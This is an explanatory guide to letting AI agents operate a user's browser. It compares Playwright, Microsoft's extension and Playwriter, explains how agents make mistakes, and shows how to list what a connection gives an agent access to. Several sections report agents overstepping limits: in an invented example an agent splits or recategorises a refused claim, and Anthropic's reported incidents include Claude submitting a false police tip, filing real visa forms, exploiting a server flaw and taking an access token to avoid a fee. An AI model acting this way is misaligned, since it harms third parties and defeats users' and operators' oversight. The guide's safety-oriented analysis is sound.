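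The alternative is an isolated profile:

```json
"args": ["@playwright/mcp@latest", "--isolated"]
```

Playwright then keeps the profile in memory and discards it when the browser closes. A user can load sign-ins from a saved file with `--storage-state` instead of signing in by hand, but a thief could copy that file and the session cookies in it.

With an isolated profile, the user would sign in to the supplier's portal and the expenses system for every claim. This is practical because Playwright shows the browser window by default, so the user can type in the password and any code from their phone. With a persistent profile, the user signs in once, and both accounts are still signed in the next month. That is convenient for a monthly claim, but it also lets an agent in the same project use the expenses system when the user has asked for something else.

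Neither profile is signed in to the user's email at first. But if the expenses system uses the same single sign-on service as the employer's email, signing in to expenses may let the agent open the email without a password. The user can check by opening the webmail page in the agent's browser after signing in to expenses.

Playwright's *Configuration* also describes the `--user-data-dir` option, which sets the profile's folder and can't be combined with `--isolated`. It is useful for running two agents at once, because each can have its own persistent profile.

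### Playwriter, a third-party alternative

Playwriter is an open-source extension, with 10,000 users in November 2026, that also connects agents to the everyday browser. It works much like Microsoft's, with `chrome.debugger` on one side and a relay on port 19988 of localhost on the other. Its line in the agent program's settings is:

```json
"args": ["-y", "playwriter@latest"]
```

With Playwriter, the user clicks the extension's icon on each tab the agent may control, instead of choosing from a list, and the icon turns green. Playwriter's documentation is more definite than Microsoft's about other tabs. It states that the agent can't reach a tab the user hasn't connected, and that the debugger doesn't automatically attach to tabs the user opens later.

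The agent can still create its own tabs, which use the same profile and cookies. The `PLAYWRITER_AUTO_ENABLE` setting gives the agent a blank tab if the user hasn't clicked the icon on any tab. The agent can then open any address in that tab, including the user's webmail. Playwriter therefore protects the user's open tabs much better than the accounts those tabs are logged in to.

Playwriter gives the agent a single tool, which runs any Playwright code the model writes. One call can find a row in a table, press the button next to it and save the resulting file. This uses less of the model's limited context than a dozen separate tools, but it is harder to supervise, because a user checking an action before it happens has to read a short program instead of a request to click "Download". Playwright's server has a comparable tool, which Microsoft named `browser_run_code_unsafe` and recommends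 only for trusted agent programs.

Parts of Playwriter's store page are outdated or too favorable to the product. It says that Playwright's server opens a new Chrome with no logins, but with Microsoft's extension the server can use a tab that is already open and logged in. It also says that nothing leaves the user's machine, but an agent that uses a cloud model sends page content to that model, and the same page advertises remote control of the browser over the internet. The page presents the lack of confirmation dialogs as an advantage. Some users will find this convenient, but Microsoft's approval page helps protect against connections the user didn't ask for.

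### Choosing a route

For the expense task, the first option to try is a browser that Playwright opens itself. If both sites accept a sign-in there, the agent can do the whole task without access to the everyday profile. If the company's sign-on rejects the new browser, or the portal needs an extension the user has already installed, Microsoft's extension without the token is the better choice. The user shares the supplier's tab, approves the connection and watches for tabs in the green group that the task doesn't need. Remote debugging of the everyday browser would also work, but it exposes every open tab, though the task involves only two websites.

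| Route | Option | Profile the agent uses | What the user approves | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playwright's own browser, isolated | `--isolated` | A temporary one | Nothing, but the user signs in each time | A single task on sites that accept a new sign-in |
| Playwright's own browser, persistent | None (the default) | A separate one for each project | Nothing, but the user signs in once | A repeated task, such as a monthly expense claim |
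| Debugging port | `--cdp-endpoint=http://localhost:9222` | A separate one in a folder the user names | Nothing after starting the browser | Several tools that need the same browser, or an app built on Electron |
| Microsoft's extension | `--extension` | The everyday one, starting from a chosen tab | Each connection and its tab | Sites that work only in the user's own browser |
| Microsoft's extension with the token | `--extension` and the token | The everyday one | Nothing after setup | Unattended tests, in a profile with only test accounts |
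| Permission for remote debugging | `--cdp-endpoint=chrome` or `--autoConnect` | The everyday one, with every open tab | A Chrome setting, then a dialog for each session | A developer investigating a fault in a page that is already open |
| Playwriter | `playwriter@latest` | The everyday one, starting from tabs the user clicks | Each tab, unless automatic enabling is on | An agent that needs to run longer Playwright programs, under a technical user's supervision |

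## How the agent operates a page, and the mistakes it makes

An agent works in steps, and between them it has only the last description of the page it received, whereas a person sees the page change continuously. Many of the agent's mistakes begin when that description is incomplete or out of date.

### The loop

With Playwright, the model reads an accessibility snapshot of the page, chooses an element and makes a tool call to act on it. Before clicking, Playwright checks that the element is visible, has stopped moving and has nothing covering it. The model then has to work out from a new snapshot whether the action succeeded.

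Playwright demonstrates this with a to-do list. The first snapshot has a text box with the reference `e5`. The agent types "Buy groceries" there and submits it. The next snapshot contains a checkbox, the new item and the words "1 item left", which is clearer confirmation than most business systems give.

If the page has removed an element since the last snapshot, a call that uses the element's reference fails and the agent has to take a new snapshot. This failure prevents the agent from clicking whatever has replaced the element. Timing causes more trouble because Playwright can't always detect when a page has finished loading. Some pages load their figures seconds after everything else. The agent can call `browser_wait_for` to pause until certain text appears or a set time has passed, but the model must first detect that something is missing.

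### The expense claim in ten calls

Suppose the supplier's portal and the expenses system are open in two tabs of the agent's browser, and the user has asked the agent to claim for invoice INV-2047. The snapshot below is invented and much shorter than a real one:

```
- heading "Invoices" [level=1] [ref=e3]
- table [ref=e6]:
  - row "INV-2041 14 Nov 2026 $186.40 Paid" [ref=e9]:
    - link "INV-2041" [ref=e10]
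    - button "Download PDF" [ref=e12]
  - row "INV-2047 28 Nov 2026 $186.40 Paid" [ref=e15]:
    - link "INV-2047" [ref=e16]
    - button "Download PDF" [ref=e18]
    - button [ref=e19]
```

The whole task, also invented, could then run as follows:

| Call | Tool and target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `browser_snapshot` | The invoice list above |
| 2 | `browser_click` on `e18` | The invoice downloads and the page stays the same |
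| 3 | `browser_tabs`, selecting the second tab | The expenses system, with a "New claim" button |
| 4 | `browser_click` on "New claim" | A page containing only the word "Loading" |
| 5 | `browser_wait_for` with the text "Amount" | The claim form |
| 6 | `browser_fill_form` with the supplier, invoice number, date and amount | The form with four values in it |
| 7 | `browser_click` on "Attach receipt" | A request for a file |
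| 8 | `browser_file_upload` with the invoice | The file's name below the form |
| 9 | `browser_snapshot` | The complete form, including the approver's name |
| 10 | `browser_click` on "Submit claim" | "Claim 7713 submitted" |

In call 2, the agent had to choose between two buttons with the same label, next to invoices for the same amount. Only the row distinguished them. If it had chosen `e12`, every later step would have looked normal, but the claim would have had the wrong receipt.

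Call 9, which reads the form back before submission, is optional in Playwright. An agent that skips it submits whatever the form contains. Unless the system saves drafts, call 10 is the first to send the employer anything, so it is the natural place for a confirmation prompt.

Websites use confirmation dialogs to make a person stop and check, but the dialogs offer less protection when an agent operates the page. If the expenses system opens a dialog before submitting a $186.40 claim, the agent can accept it with `browser_handle_dialog`, and the user may never see it.

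### Snapshots, screenshots and screen coordinates

An agent can also work from screenshots. The model receives a picture, estimates where the button is and returns the coordinates of a point to click. The two methods miss different things:

| Content | Accessibility snapshot | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| A chart or form drawn on a canvas, or a scanned invoice | Usually missing | Visible |
| A button with an icon but no label | Listed without a name | Icon visible |
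| Text in the same colour as the background | Usually listed | Not visible |
| Content further down the page | Listed if the page has loaded it | Missing until the agent scrolls |
| A long invoice number | Exact characters | Open to misreading |
| Colour, position and overlap | Mostly missing | Visible |

A canvas is an area where a page draws its own picture, and many charts, maps and design tools use one. The browser treats a canvas as one element, so a snapshot may have a single line for a drawing with fifty clickable parts. A scanned invoice causes the same difficulty because its numbers are part of an image.

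The last button in the invented snapshot, `e19`, has no name. It might print the invoice, dispute it or delete it. A person would recognise the icon, and so might an agent with a screenshot, but an agent using only the snapshot has to guess or leave the button alone. Websites that label their controls for blind users are therefore also safer for agents to operate.

A snapshot can also contain text that the user can't see on the page, which gives an attacker a place to hide instructions.

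Coordinates are also more likely than references to fail when the page layout changes. Suppose the agent takes a screenshot, and then a notice appears at the top of the portal and pushes the table down by one row. A click aimed at the button for INV-2047 now lands on the button for INV-2041. With a reference, Playwright still finds the right button after it moves.

Playwright's server offers a screenshot tool by default, so an agent can look at a picture of the page when the snapshot is missing something. To click at a point in that picture, the agent needs extra tools, which the user enables with `--caps=vision`. Without them, the agent can look at a canvas but has no ordinary tool for clicking a particular spot in it. An agent that works mainly from pictures can retrieve the page's text to check a number, if its software allows.

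Snapshots cost far less than screenshots, according to Playwright, which gives no figures. Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about four characters in English. The invented snapshot takes a few hundred tokens at most. A screenshot of 1280 by 800 pixels took about 1,400 tokens by Anthropic's rule of thumb for earlier Claude models, which was to divide its area in pixels by 750.

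On a long page, a snapshot can easily use more tokens than a screenshot, because a screenshot's token count depends on its dimensions while a snapshot's grows with the page's content. At around 100 tokens a row, a table of 500 invoices takes about 50,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so reading that table once would cost about 40 cents. Playwright's `browser_find` tool reduces the number of tokens the model has to read by searching the snapshot for particular text, such as an invoice number.

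Costs also accumulate, because the agent program normally resends the earlier steps to the model with each new one. If every snapshot takes *s* tokens and the task takes *n* calls, the model receives about *s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. Ten calls with snapshots of 5,000 tokens come to 275,000 tokens, or $2.20 at the same price. The actual bill is usually lower, since providers discount repeated text and some agent programs delete old snapshots. But if the program deletes the snapshot of the supplier's page before the agent fills in the amount, the agent may rely on a faulty summary of that page.

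Some websites may eventually make both methods unnecessary. WebMCP, an experimental standard, lets a page offer its own tools, and Playwright passes the current tab's tools to the agent. An expenses system could offer a tool that accepts an amount and a receipt, so the agent wouldn't have to find the right boxes. But the website supplies the tool's description and results, and Playwright warns users to treat both as untrusted.

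### How often agents complete their tasks

On short computer tasks, the best agents now score higher than the people tested for comparison. OSWorld-Verified is a benchmark of 369 everyday tasks on a Linux desktop, such as working with files, spreadsheets and settings. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, from August 2026, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. The model had up to 100 steps per task and worked from pictures of the screen, without the accessibility tree, the browser or system data from which snapshots are made. The best system of any kind reached 90.2%. gentic.news gives the human score as 72.4%.

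Longer tasks remain much harder. The OSWorld 2.0 benchmark has tasks closer to office work. One example in Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* is submitting a reimbursement claim in a system called ExpenseFlow. The benchmark has a partial score, which gives credit for each part the agent gets right, and a strict score, which counts only tasks it completes in full.

| System | Partial score | Strict score | Conditions |
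|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Up to 500 steps, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | $15.70 per task |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | An offline subset, about 40 minutes per task |

Steel.dev warns against comparing the Fable result directly with results under the official settings. For a user, the gap between the partial-credit score and the strict score matters more than how the systems rank. An expense claim with the right supplier, date and receipt but the wrong amount would earn most of the partial credit, yet the user would still have filed a false claim. Under strict scoring, Fable 5.1 left more than half of the tasks incomplete or at least partly wrong.

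Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from an error, it completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. Real agents can recover, because the next snapshot often shows the error. They are less likely to recover when a wrong step produces a page that looks right, as with the two invoices.

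Agents have become both faster and more accurate. In OpenAI's tests on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task, while GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took 40 minutes. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, Astra and an update to OpenAI's agent software together finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as Sol did before the update. But faster actions give a person supervising the agent less time to notice a wrong one, and 40 minutes is still too long for most people to watch attentively.

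### Harm without an attacker

A failed task is often harmless because the agent stops and the user does the task, such as filing a claim, by hand. The harmful mistakes are wrong actions that the website accepts.

Sending something to the wrong person is one of the easiest mistakes for an agent to make. An expenses form might require an approver and suggest names as the agent types "Sarah". If the agent picks the first of three Sarahs and she is the wrong one, a stranger in another department receives the claim, including an invoice with the user's delivery address. A watching user can see the wrong name in the field, but perhaps for only a few seconds before the agent submits the form. The confirmation looks the same whichever Sarah the agent picked.

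The agent can submit a form twice if it takes its next snapshot before the page has responded. If it clicks "Submit claim" and the system takes ten seconds to respond, the snapshot still contains the form, and the model may conclude that the click failed and try again. The user sees the agent press the button twice or fill in the form again, and later finds two claim numbers instead of one. A well-built website rejects the duplicate, but older internal tools often don't. A careful agent would check the list of claims for the first one before retrying.

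An agent can also destroy existing work. Playwright's usual method of filling in a text field replaces the existing contents. If the user had left open a half-written claim with a paragraph explaining an unusual purchase, the agent could mistake it for the new form and type over the explanation. If the system saves automatically, the old text may then be gone. The user would see new text replace the old, perhaps followed by a small "Saved" notice, but is unlikely to notice the loss unless they remember what the field contained.

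The last kind of mistake is working around a refusal. Suppose the expenses system rejects the claim because purchases over $150 need advance approval. The agent should stop and report this, but it might instead split the claim in two, or change the category from "Equipment" to "Travel" until the system accepts it. A user watching the tab would see an error message, then the same form with different values. A user who checks only the result would see a successful claim, and might later have to explain to their employer why they evaded its spending rules.

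This mistake is the most worrying of the four because a more capable model won't necessarily avoid it. Such a model is less likely to confuse two Sarahs, but it is also better at finding a way past an obstacle. The agent's instructions and training have to determine when it should give up.

### Tests of unsafe actions

JingYi Yang and colleagues built RiOSWorld (2025) to measure how agents handle risky situations on a computer. Its 492 tasks cover 13 types of risk. Some come from the user's own request, such as one that would damage files or publish something harmful. The rest come from what the agent encounters, such as a phishing page or a misleading pop-up. They scored separately whether the agent set out to do the unsafe thing and whether it succeeded.

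On average, the agents set out to take the unsafe action in about 85% of cases and succeeded in about 60%. Every task contained a danger by design, and many involved an attacker, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary task such as an expense claim goes wrong. They show that agents of the time seldom recognised a danger and stopped. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old.

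Newer models do much better on some tests of this kind. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a total failure rate of 0.8% for that model on a test of reckless actions, compared with 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. In a harder test in Anthropic's coding tool, where the testers had written the beginning of the model's response, Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18–25% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 40–48%. None of these tests uses RiOSWorld's tasks, so the 0.8% can't be compared with RiOSWorld's 85%.

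Anthropic also monitored Mythos Preview in use and found it circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. Even that rate can mean many cases, because an agent may produce a hundred responses in one long task and a provider's models produce enormous numbers of them every day. A new model can also be worse than earlier ones in some respects. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

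Safety tests may also make agents look worse than they are in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real situations, where the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six did better in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but results shifted substantially when it was told the test's purpose, in one direction if that purpose was correct and in the opposite direction if it was false. Some of the failures may therefore come from models wrongly guessing what the tester wanted.

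This is encouraging, but a comparison of success rates doesn't rule out rare failures, and Anthropic has documented several on real websites.

### What Claude did on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes what its Claude models had done online during tests and in the company's own work. None of the cases involved an attack on the models. Anthropic sorted the cases into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a page-fetching tool.

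On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false homicide tip through a public form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It was working on an automated test in which it had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a suspect. Claude left the name and contact fields empty.

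Anthropic's instructions ruled out buying anything, signing in, opening accounts, giving personal details and making destructive submissions, but they didn't rule out submitting forms in general. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, but the police still received a false statement. A user who gives an agent a list of forbidden actions can leave a similar gap. An instruction never to submit a form without asking would have covered this case.

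The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in the site's records. Anthropic had discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted. Most accounts say the company notified the police on 7 October, but its own report gives 8 October. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

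Anthropic took so long to detect the tip partly because it checked cybersecurity tests first. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company began reviewing records of its models' work in July. It later added other tests with internet access, and searched for less serious incidents only after finding no more severe ones. The tip was an ordinary form submission, with no break-in to attract attention.

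Claude also submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the final step. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load. If the report is right, an agent asked to "try out" the expenses system without submitting anything could submit a real claim if it can't find a test mode.

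The other cases took more skill. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a scientific tool on a university's website, so it found a script on the server that would return any file. It used the script to read the script's code, found a flaw in it, and ran commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete the task as given.

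Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and said that, to its knowledge, none of the cases involved customer data. It briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. When Anthropic tried the new tools on the cases in the report, they blocked every one, but this was a limited test because the company already knew what those cases looked like. Anthropic is also changing its training, but acknowledges that training alone isn't yet enough.

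The report doesn't show how common the behaviour is. Rijo points out that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of records it had reviewed, and that the review was still under way. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

A person watching the browser could have caught the false tip, because they would have seen the agent type an invented memory into a police form. Working around a restriction can be much harder to see. If an agent takes a token from a page's code and sends requests straight to the server, the page may not change, and the user would have to read the agent's tool calls to find out what it did.

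## Listing what the connection gives the agent access to

Users can't foresee every mistake an agent might make, but they can find out beforehand which accounts, files and programs a mistake could affect. The connection's name doesn't reliably show this, because an agent connected to one tab may open others, and one of Playwright's browser tools runs code outside the browser.

### How to make the list

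The user can make the list once the connection is in the agent program's settings, before giving the agent any task.

1. Identify the browser profile the agent will use. Someone with several Chrome profiles should check which of them has the extension.
2. Open the agent program's list of tools. Look for tools that switch tabs, read cookies, upload files or run code, and for tools that have nothing to do with the browser. An agent that also has a terminal may be able to read files however carefully the user has set up the browser connection.
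3. List the accounts that are signed in. The browsing history and the saved passwords are useful reminders. Next to each account, note the most damaging thing a signed-in person could do there, such as sending money or deleting records.
4. Find out which folders the agent can take files from.
5. List the programs on the computer that have pages on localhost, such as a database's control panel or a website under development. Some ask for no password because their makers assumed that only the user could open them.
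6. Find out which company runs the model and what it stores.
7. Mark each power as granted, ruled out or unclear, and treat the unclear ones as granted.

A harmless test can settle some of the unclear cases. For local files, the user can save a made-up sentence in a text file outside the agent's folder and ask the agent to read it out. If the agent succeeds, it can read files outside its folder. An error from the tool suggests that the software restricts access, but a refusal shows only that the model did not try. Asking the agent what it can access is even less reliable, because a model can be wrong about its own tools.

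### The powers by route

In this table, "likely" means the official documentation implies that the agent has a power, and "unclear" means the documentation leaves the question open. "Whole desktop" means the agent has the operating system's permission to see the screen and control apps. The last row names the documentation for each column.

| Power | Video only | One tab by extension | Whole profile by remote debugging | Separate profile | Whole desktop |
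|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other tabs | Only what a shared window or screen shows | Can open new ones; unclear for tabs the user opened | All open tabs | Only tabs in the agent's browser | Likely any tab it can click on |
| Cookies and site storage | No | Likely for sites it opens; unclear for the rest | Everything in the profile | Only what the separate profile holds | Likely able to use them through the browser; unclear if it can read them |
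| Typed and saved passwords | Any visible in the picture | Likely those typed in its tabs; unclear for saved ones | Likely those typed in any tab; unclear for saved ones | Likely those typed there; unclear for saved ones | Any visible on the screen; unclear for saved ones |
| Downloads | No | Likely; unclear where the file goes | Likely; unclear where the file goes | Likely | Likely |
| Uploads | No | Files in the agent's workspace | The same with Playwright; unclear with Google's server | Files in the agent's workspace | Likely any file the user can open |
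| Other local files | Only if visible | Off by default | Off by default with Playwright; unclear with Google's server | Off by default | Likely any file the user can open |
| Localhost services | Only if visible | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Code outside the browser | No | Yes, if the agent has the run-code tool | The same with Playwright; unclear with Google's server | Yes, if the agent has the run-code tool | Likely, if it can open a terminal |
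| Data sent to the model provider | Likely pictures of whatever the user shares | Page text and screenshots from its tabs | Page text and screenshots from any tab | Page text and screenshots from the agent's browser | Likely screenshots of any app |
| Official documentation | W3C | Chrome for Developers, Playwright | Google, Playwright | Playwright | OpenAI |

Chrome lets an extension with the debugger permission take over tabs the user already had open. According to Chrome for Developers, such an extension can attach to more than one tab and request a list of everything available for debugging, with titles and addresses. If Microsoft's extension keeps to the tab the user picked, that limit comes from Microsoft's own code, which an update can change.

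By default, Playwright lets the agent use files only from its workspace, which is usually the folder open in the agent program. If Chrome saves the supplier's invoice in the Downloads folder, the agent may be unable to attach it to the expense claim. The `--allow-unrestricted-file-access` option fixes this, but it also lets the agent upload the user's other files and open them as pages in the browser. Copying the invoice into the workspace by hand is safer. Playwright describes the default restriction as a defence against unintended access and warns that it doesn't stop deliberate attempts.

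The model provider may also receive more than the page displays. Playwright can list the network requests a page has made since it loaded. If an expenses system downloads a whole department's claims but shows only the user's, an agent that inspects this traffic could see every claim.

An agent can also change what the user sees. Playwright can answer a page's request with invented data, which developers do when testing a website. In one of Google's examples for auto-connect, the agent moves a misplaced "Submit" button by adding styling to the open tab. Such changes affect only the user's copy of the page, so someone who checks a claim in a tab the agent has been working in can't be certain that the employer received the amount shown. They could check by opening the claim on a phone.

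### What "all data in your browser profile" includes

Google's warning about auto-connect covers much more than the two tabs a user probably has in mind when filing an expense claim. Their browser profile may also hold valid cookies for the bank they visited that morning and a shop they last used in the spring. The agent could use either account even if its site isn't open in a tab.

If the agent reads a cookie's value, that value can also become part of the conversation with the model. The provider's stored record could then contain a value that gives access to the account until the cookie expires or the user signs out.

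Google's warning also covers session storage, which normally lasts until the user closes the tab, and local storage, which remains after the browser closes. A site may use either one to keep a half-written message or a token that works much like a session cookie. The warning also includes any other data that JavaScript can obtain in the browser, which could include the user's location if they have allowed the site to see it.

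The agent also gets access to the user's browser extensions. An unlocked password manager might fill in the sign-in form for a site the user has signed out of, so signing out of a bank's site before connecting the agent may not keep the agent out of the account.

Google doesn't mention passwords saved in Chrome. Once Chrome has filled a password into a page, code running in that page can usually read it. It is unclear whether the agent can also open the full list of saved passwords, and a cautious user would assume it can.

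### Running code outside the browser

Playwright calls its `browser_run_code_unsafe` tool "RCE-equivalent". RCE stands for remote code execution, which means someone elsewhere can run code of their choice on a computer. Security researchers mostly use the term for serious flaws, such as those in Zoom's annotation feature, but here it describes a tool that works as intended.

Playwright's own example is a script of a few lines that counts the items in a to-do list. The same tool could download forty invoices in one go. The browser stops an ordinary page's code from searching the disk or starting programs, but the script runs in the Playwright server's process, which normally has the same permissions as the user who started it. The user should therefore assume that a script could read their tax return, delete a folder of work or install a program, despite the restriction on local files.

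A separate browser profile keeps the user's accounts out of the agent's browser. But the server controlling that browser still runs on the user's computer, where the everyday profile's files are stored.

Playwright's advice to enable the tool only for trusted agent programs is sound, but the model writes the script and the program only passes it on. The model often does so after reading pages that strangers wrote, so even a user who trusts the program's maker has reason to worry about a particular script. Playwright lists no command-line option named for this tool, so the user has to find it in the agent program's own list and, if the program allows, switch it off there.

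### How one account opens others

The agent can reach more than the accounts signed in at the start, because those accounts can give it access to others. To list them all, the user can start with the signed-in accounts, add any others that each one can open, and repeat this for each new account until there are no more to add.

Suppose the user shares the supplier's tab through Microsoft's extension, and the agent opens the expenses system in a second tab. If the user signed in to that system through their employer's single sign-on service, the agent may also be able to open the payroll system, shared documents and work mailbox.

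Access to the user's mailbox can also give the agent access to many other accounts, because most websites will email a reset link to anyone who has forgotten their password. The agent could request a link from the employer's travel-booking site, open the message and choose a new password, even if the user had never signed in to that site in this browser. A second check on a phone or a physical security key would stop the agent, but a code sent by email wouldn't, because it arrives in the same mailbox. If the user's private email is also signed in, the list could include shops, social media and perhaps a pension account.

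A request involving two websites can give the agent access to most of the user's work accounts. An agent filing a claim has no reason to reset anyone's password, and almost certainly won't. But the list shows how far the damage could spread if the agent makes a serious mistake or follows an attacker's instructions.

Some access continues after the browser closes. Suppose the expenses system has a button labelled "Connect your mailbox to import receipts". An agent looking for a way to attach the invoice might press it and approve the request that follows. The mail service then gives the expenses system a token that lets the system's servers read the user's messages. The token keeps working after the user closes the tab, disconnects the agent or shuts down the computer. Changing the password may not cancel it either, depending on the mail service. To cancel the token, the user has to remove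 the expenses system from the mail account's list of connected apps, but may not know it is there.

For this reason, the list should also include lasting changes the agent could make in each account. Besides connecting apps, the agent could add a forwarding address to a mailbox, change a recovery phone number or invite another person to a shared folder.

### Measuring what an agent can bring about

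*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's authority by the results it could bring about instead of by its settings. The paper examines three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode, in 13 configurations. Its method also applies to browser agents, though its numbers don't, because coding agents work mainly with files and commands.

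The researchers listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a credentials file. For each outcome, they looked for the smallest groups of participants that could bring it about. The participants are the agent, the user and, in some configurations, a second model that reviews requests. A group counts only if removing any one member would leave the rest unable to bring about the outcome.

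In the expense task, one possible outcome is that the employer receives a claim. If the agent can press "Submit claim" by itself, it can cause that outcome alone. If the agent program holds every submission until the user approves it, the outcome requires both the agent and the user. But if the agent could also submit the form with a script, and the program didn't require approval for scripts, the agent could again act alone and the approval step would no longer protect the user.

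Chen and colleagues calculate two figures for each configuration. System Authority is the share of the listed outcomes that it makes possible. Authority Separation is the average size of the smallest group needed for each possible outcome. When Codex asks for approval, 597 of the 599 outcomes are possible, giving a System Authority of 0.997. The agent can bring about 318 of them alone and needs the user for the other 279, so the separation is:

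(318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 1.467

Full Access mode adds only two outcomes, fewer than a user would expect from the name, which makes all 599 possible. Its main effect is to raise the share of outcomes the agent can bring about alone from 53% to 100%, so the separation falls to 1.

OpenCode's modes are misleading in a different way. Its Plan mode blocks the agent's usual tool for editing files but leaves it a terminal, which it can also use to change files. The same 537 outcomes are possible in Plan mode as in the ordinary Build mode, and the agent can bring about all of them alone. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the terminal, which cuts the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

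Playwright's default setting blocks one way to read local files, but an agent with the run-code tool can read them another way. OpenCode's Plan mode has a similar gap. A user should check whether the agent has that tool before relying on the default setting to cross "local files" off the list.

Adding more agents doesn't necessarily limit what each one can do. Helpers that Codex starts have the same permissions as the agent that started them, so each can bring about the same outcomes alone. A reviewer reduces what an agent can do alone only if the agent can't proceed without the reviewer. With Gemini CLI's review by a second model switched on, the average group size in its default mode rose from 1.857 members to 2.837, while the number of possible outcomes stayed the same.

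The measure has weaknesses for someone deciding whether to connect an agent. It gives every outcome the same weight, however trivial or ruinous the harm. It also counts a user who approves everything without reading as a full participant, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people accept most permission prompts. To make up for the first weakness, a user could list only the ten outcomes they would most regret and check which ones the agent could cause alone.

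### What the user can't consent to

The user can let an agent use their sign-in, but they can't consent for the other people and companies involved. For example, an employee who has access to the expenses system to file claims may not be allowed to send its contents, including colleagues' names and claims, to a model provider. The employer decides that, usually in its rules on software and confidential data, which the agent may not know.

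A website's owner may object too, as Amazon has done in its lawsuit against Perplexity. Comet, Perplexity's agentic browser, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a user. The browser runs on the user's computer, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for using the site. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that it wouldn't allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, and objected again afterwards. Perplexity chose not to include a signal that would have shown websites when a user had activated the agent and let Amazon block it.

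Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, barring Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the injunction also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended the injunction during the appeal.

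On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned it. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to consider how this law applies to agents. The judges reasoned that the law punishes a person or company that accesses a computer without authorization, and that the assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers didn't communicate directly with Amazon's, so the user was the one accessing the store, with the assistant's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

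The ruling is good news for people who use such agents, but it is narrow. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove access by Perplexity. It didn't decide whether a user's permission can substitute for the website's, or whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. Its reasoning may not apply to a cloud browser like OpenAI's, which contacts the website from a remote computer.

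The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. If the user who grants an agent access counts as the one accessing the site, that user may also be the one breaking its terms, and the site could close their account.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law in an amended complaint of 21 September, which also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). In May, Judge Chesney had set a trial date of 27 September 2027 (Miller, 2026, *Amazon-Perplexity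 AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*).

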